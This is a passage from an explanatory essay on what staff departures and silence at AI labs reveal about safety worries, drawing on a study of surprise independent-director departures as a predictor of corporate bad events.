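Mills relied on two dozen sources rather than a survey. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, and people who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than those who don't. In February, Axios had written, without citing a poll, that most people at these companies remained bullish about their ability to steer the technology. Both accounts could be accurate, because most employees work on things other than safety and opinions may have shifted over nine months. Low turnover would not refute Mills's sources, because they were describing people who had reasons to worry and, in many cases, had not left.

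Silence from employees who stay is even harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three researchers warned their dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on staff. Such an effect would reduce complaints without making anyone less worried, and some worried employees might keep quiet and wait.

Money is a common reason to delay leaving. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026, and companies often bar employees from selling shares for several months after a listing. An employee with serious doubts might reasonably stay until the restriction ends. If many people leave Anthropic in 2027, some of them may have been waiting to sell. Comparing 2027 with a quiet 2026 would then exaggerate any change in how staff felt about safety.

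### What unexpected exits can predict

Research on company boards offers a way to learn from departures without relying on public explanations. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) examined 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010. Independent directors are board members who are not employees of the company and have no other close ties to it.

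The economists needed to separate routine departures from surprising ones. Most directors leave for routine reasons, mainly retirement, and being 70 or older roughly tripled the annual risk of leaving. The economists built a statistical model to estimate a director's chance of staying another year, based on age, other jobs, committee seats, attendance and, in one version, the company's recent performance. They classed a departure as a surprise if the model had put the director's chance of staying above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises by this definition.

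They then checked whether the company had a bad event within the next 12 months. These events included a correction of past accounts because of irregularities, a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, an acquisition that investors strongly disliked, or an extreme fall in the share price. In an average year, 18.8% of companies had at least one.

The study found no link between director departures as a whole and later bad events. Surprise departures, however, raised the chance of a bad event in the following year by about three percentage points, to roughly 22%. This signal is real but weak, because nearly four out of five companies that unexpectedly lost a director had no such event that year.

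Losing a good director might cause trouble by weakening the board, or directors might leave because they see trouble coming. To tell these explanations apart, the economists looked at 124 directors who died in office, because a death removes a director just as suddenly but not because the director expected trouble. They found no increase in bad events after these deaths, which suggests that the other directors had left because they anticipated problems.

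The test using deaths is less conclusive than the main result. In 124 cases, an average rate of 18.8% would produce about 23 bad events, and an extra three percentage points would add only about four. Random variation could easily hide an effect that small. Anticipation is still the more plausible explanation, because directors have a strong interest in protecting their reputations and often know about problems before investors do.

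The economists could find quiet departures as easily as publicized ones because companies name their directors in regular filings to shareholders, an advantage nobody studying AI labs has had. They decided against using newspaper reports, partly because journalists are more likely to cover the best-known directors. They also cite research showing that directors generally don't give their true reasons for leaving.

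With a complete staff list, someone could try the same approach on safety teams. A model could estimate each person's chance of leaving from their seniority, time at the lab, share vesting dates and recent changes of manager. Leaving after four years to start a company would probably count as expected, and leaving two months before one's first shares vested, as Coxon did, would probably count as a surprise. The surprising departures might predict a good deal even if the total number of departures predicted nothing, as happened with the directors.

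The comparison may not hold because directors and safety researchers have different reasons to stay. Directors serve part-time, and one who expects a scandal can protect their reputation by leaving early. A safety researcher who expects a dangerous release may think that staying gives them the best chance of preventing it. If the most worried researchers usually reason this way, they will leave late or not at all, and safety turnover could stay low at a lab that is heading for serious trouble.
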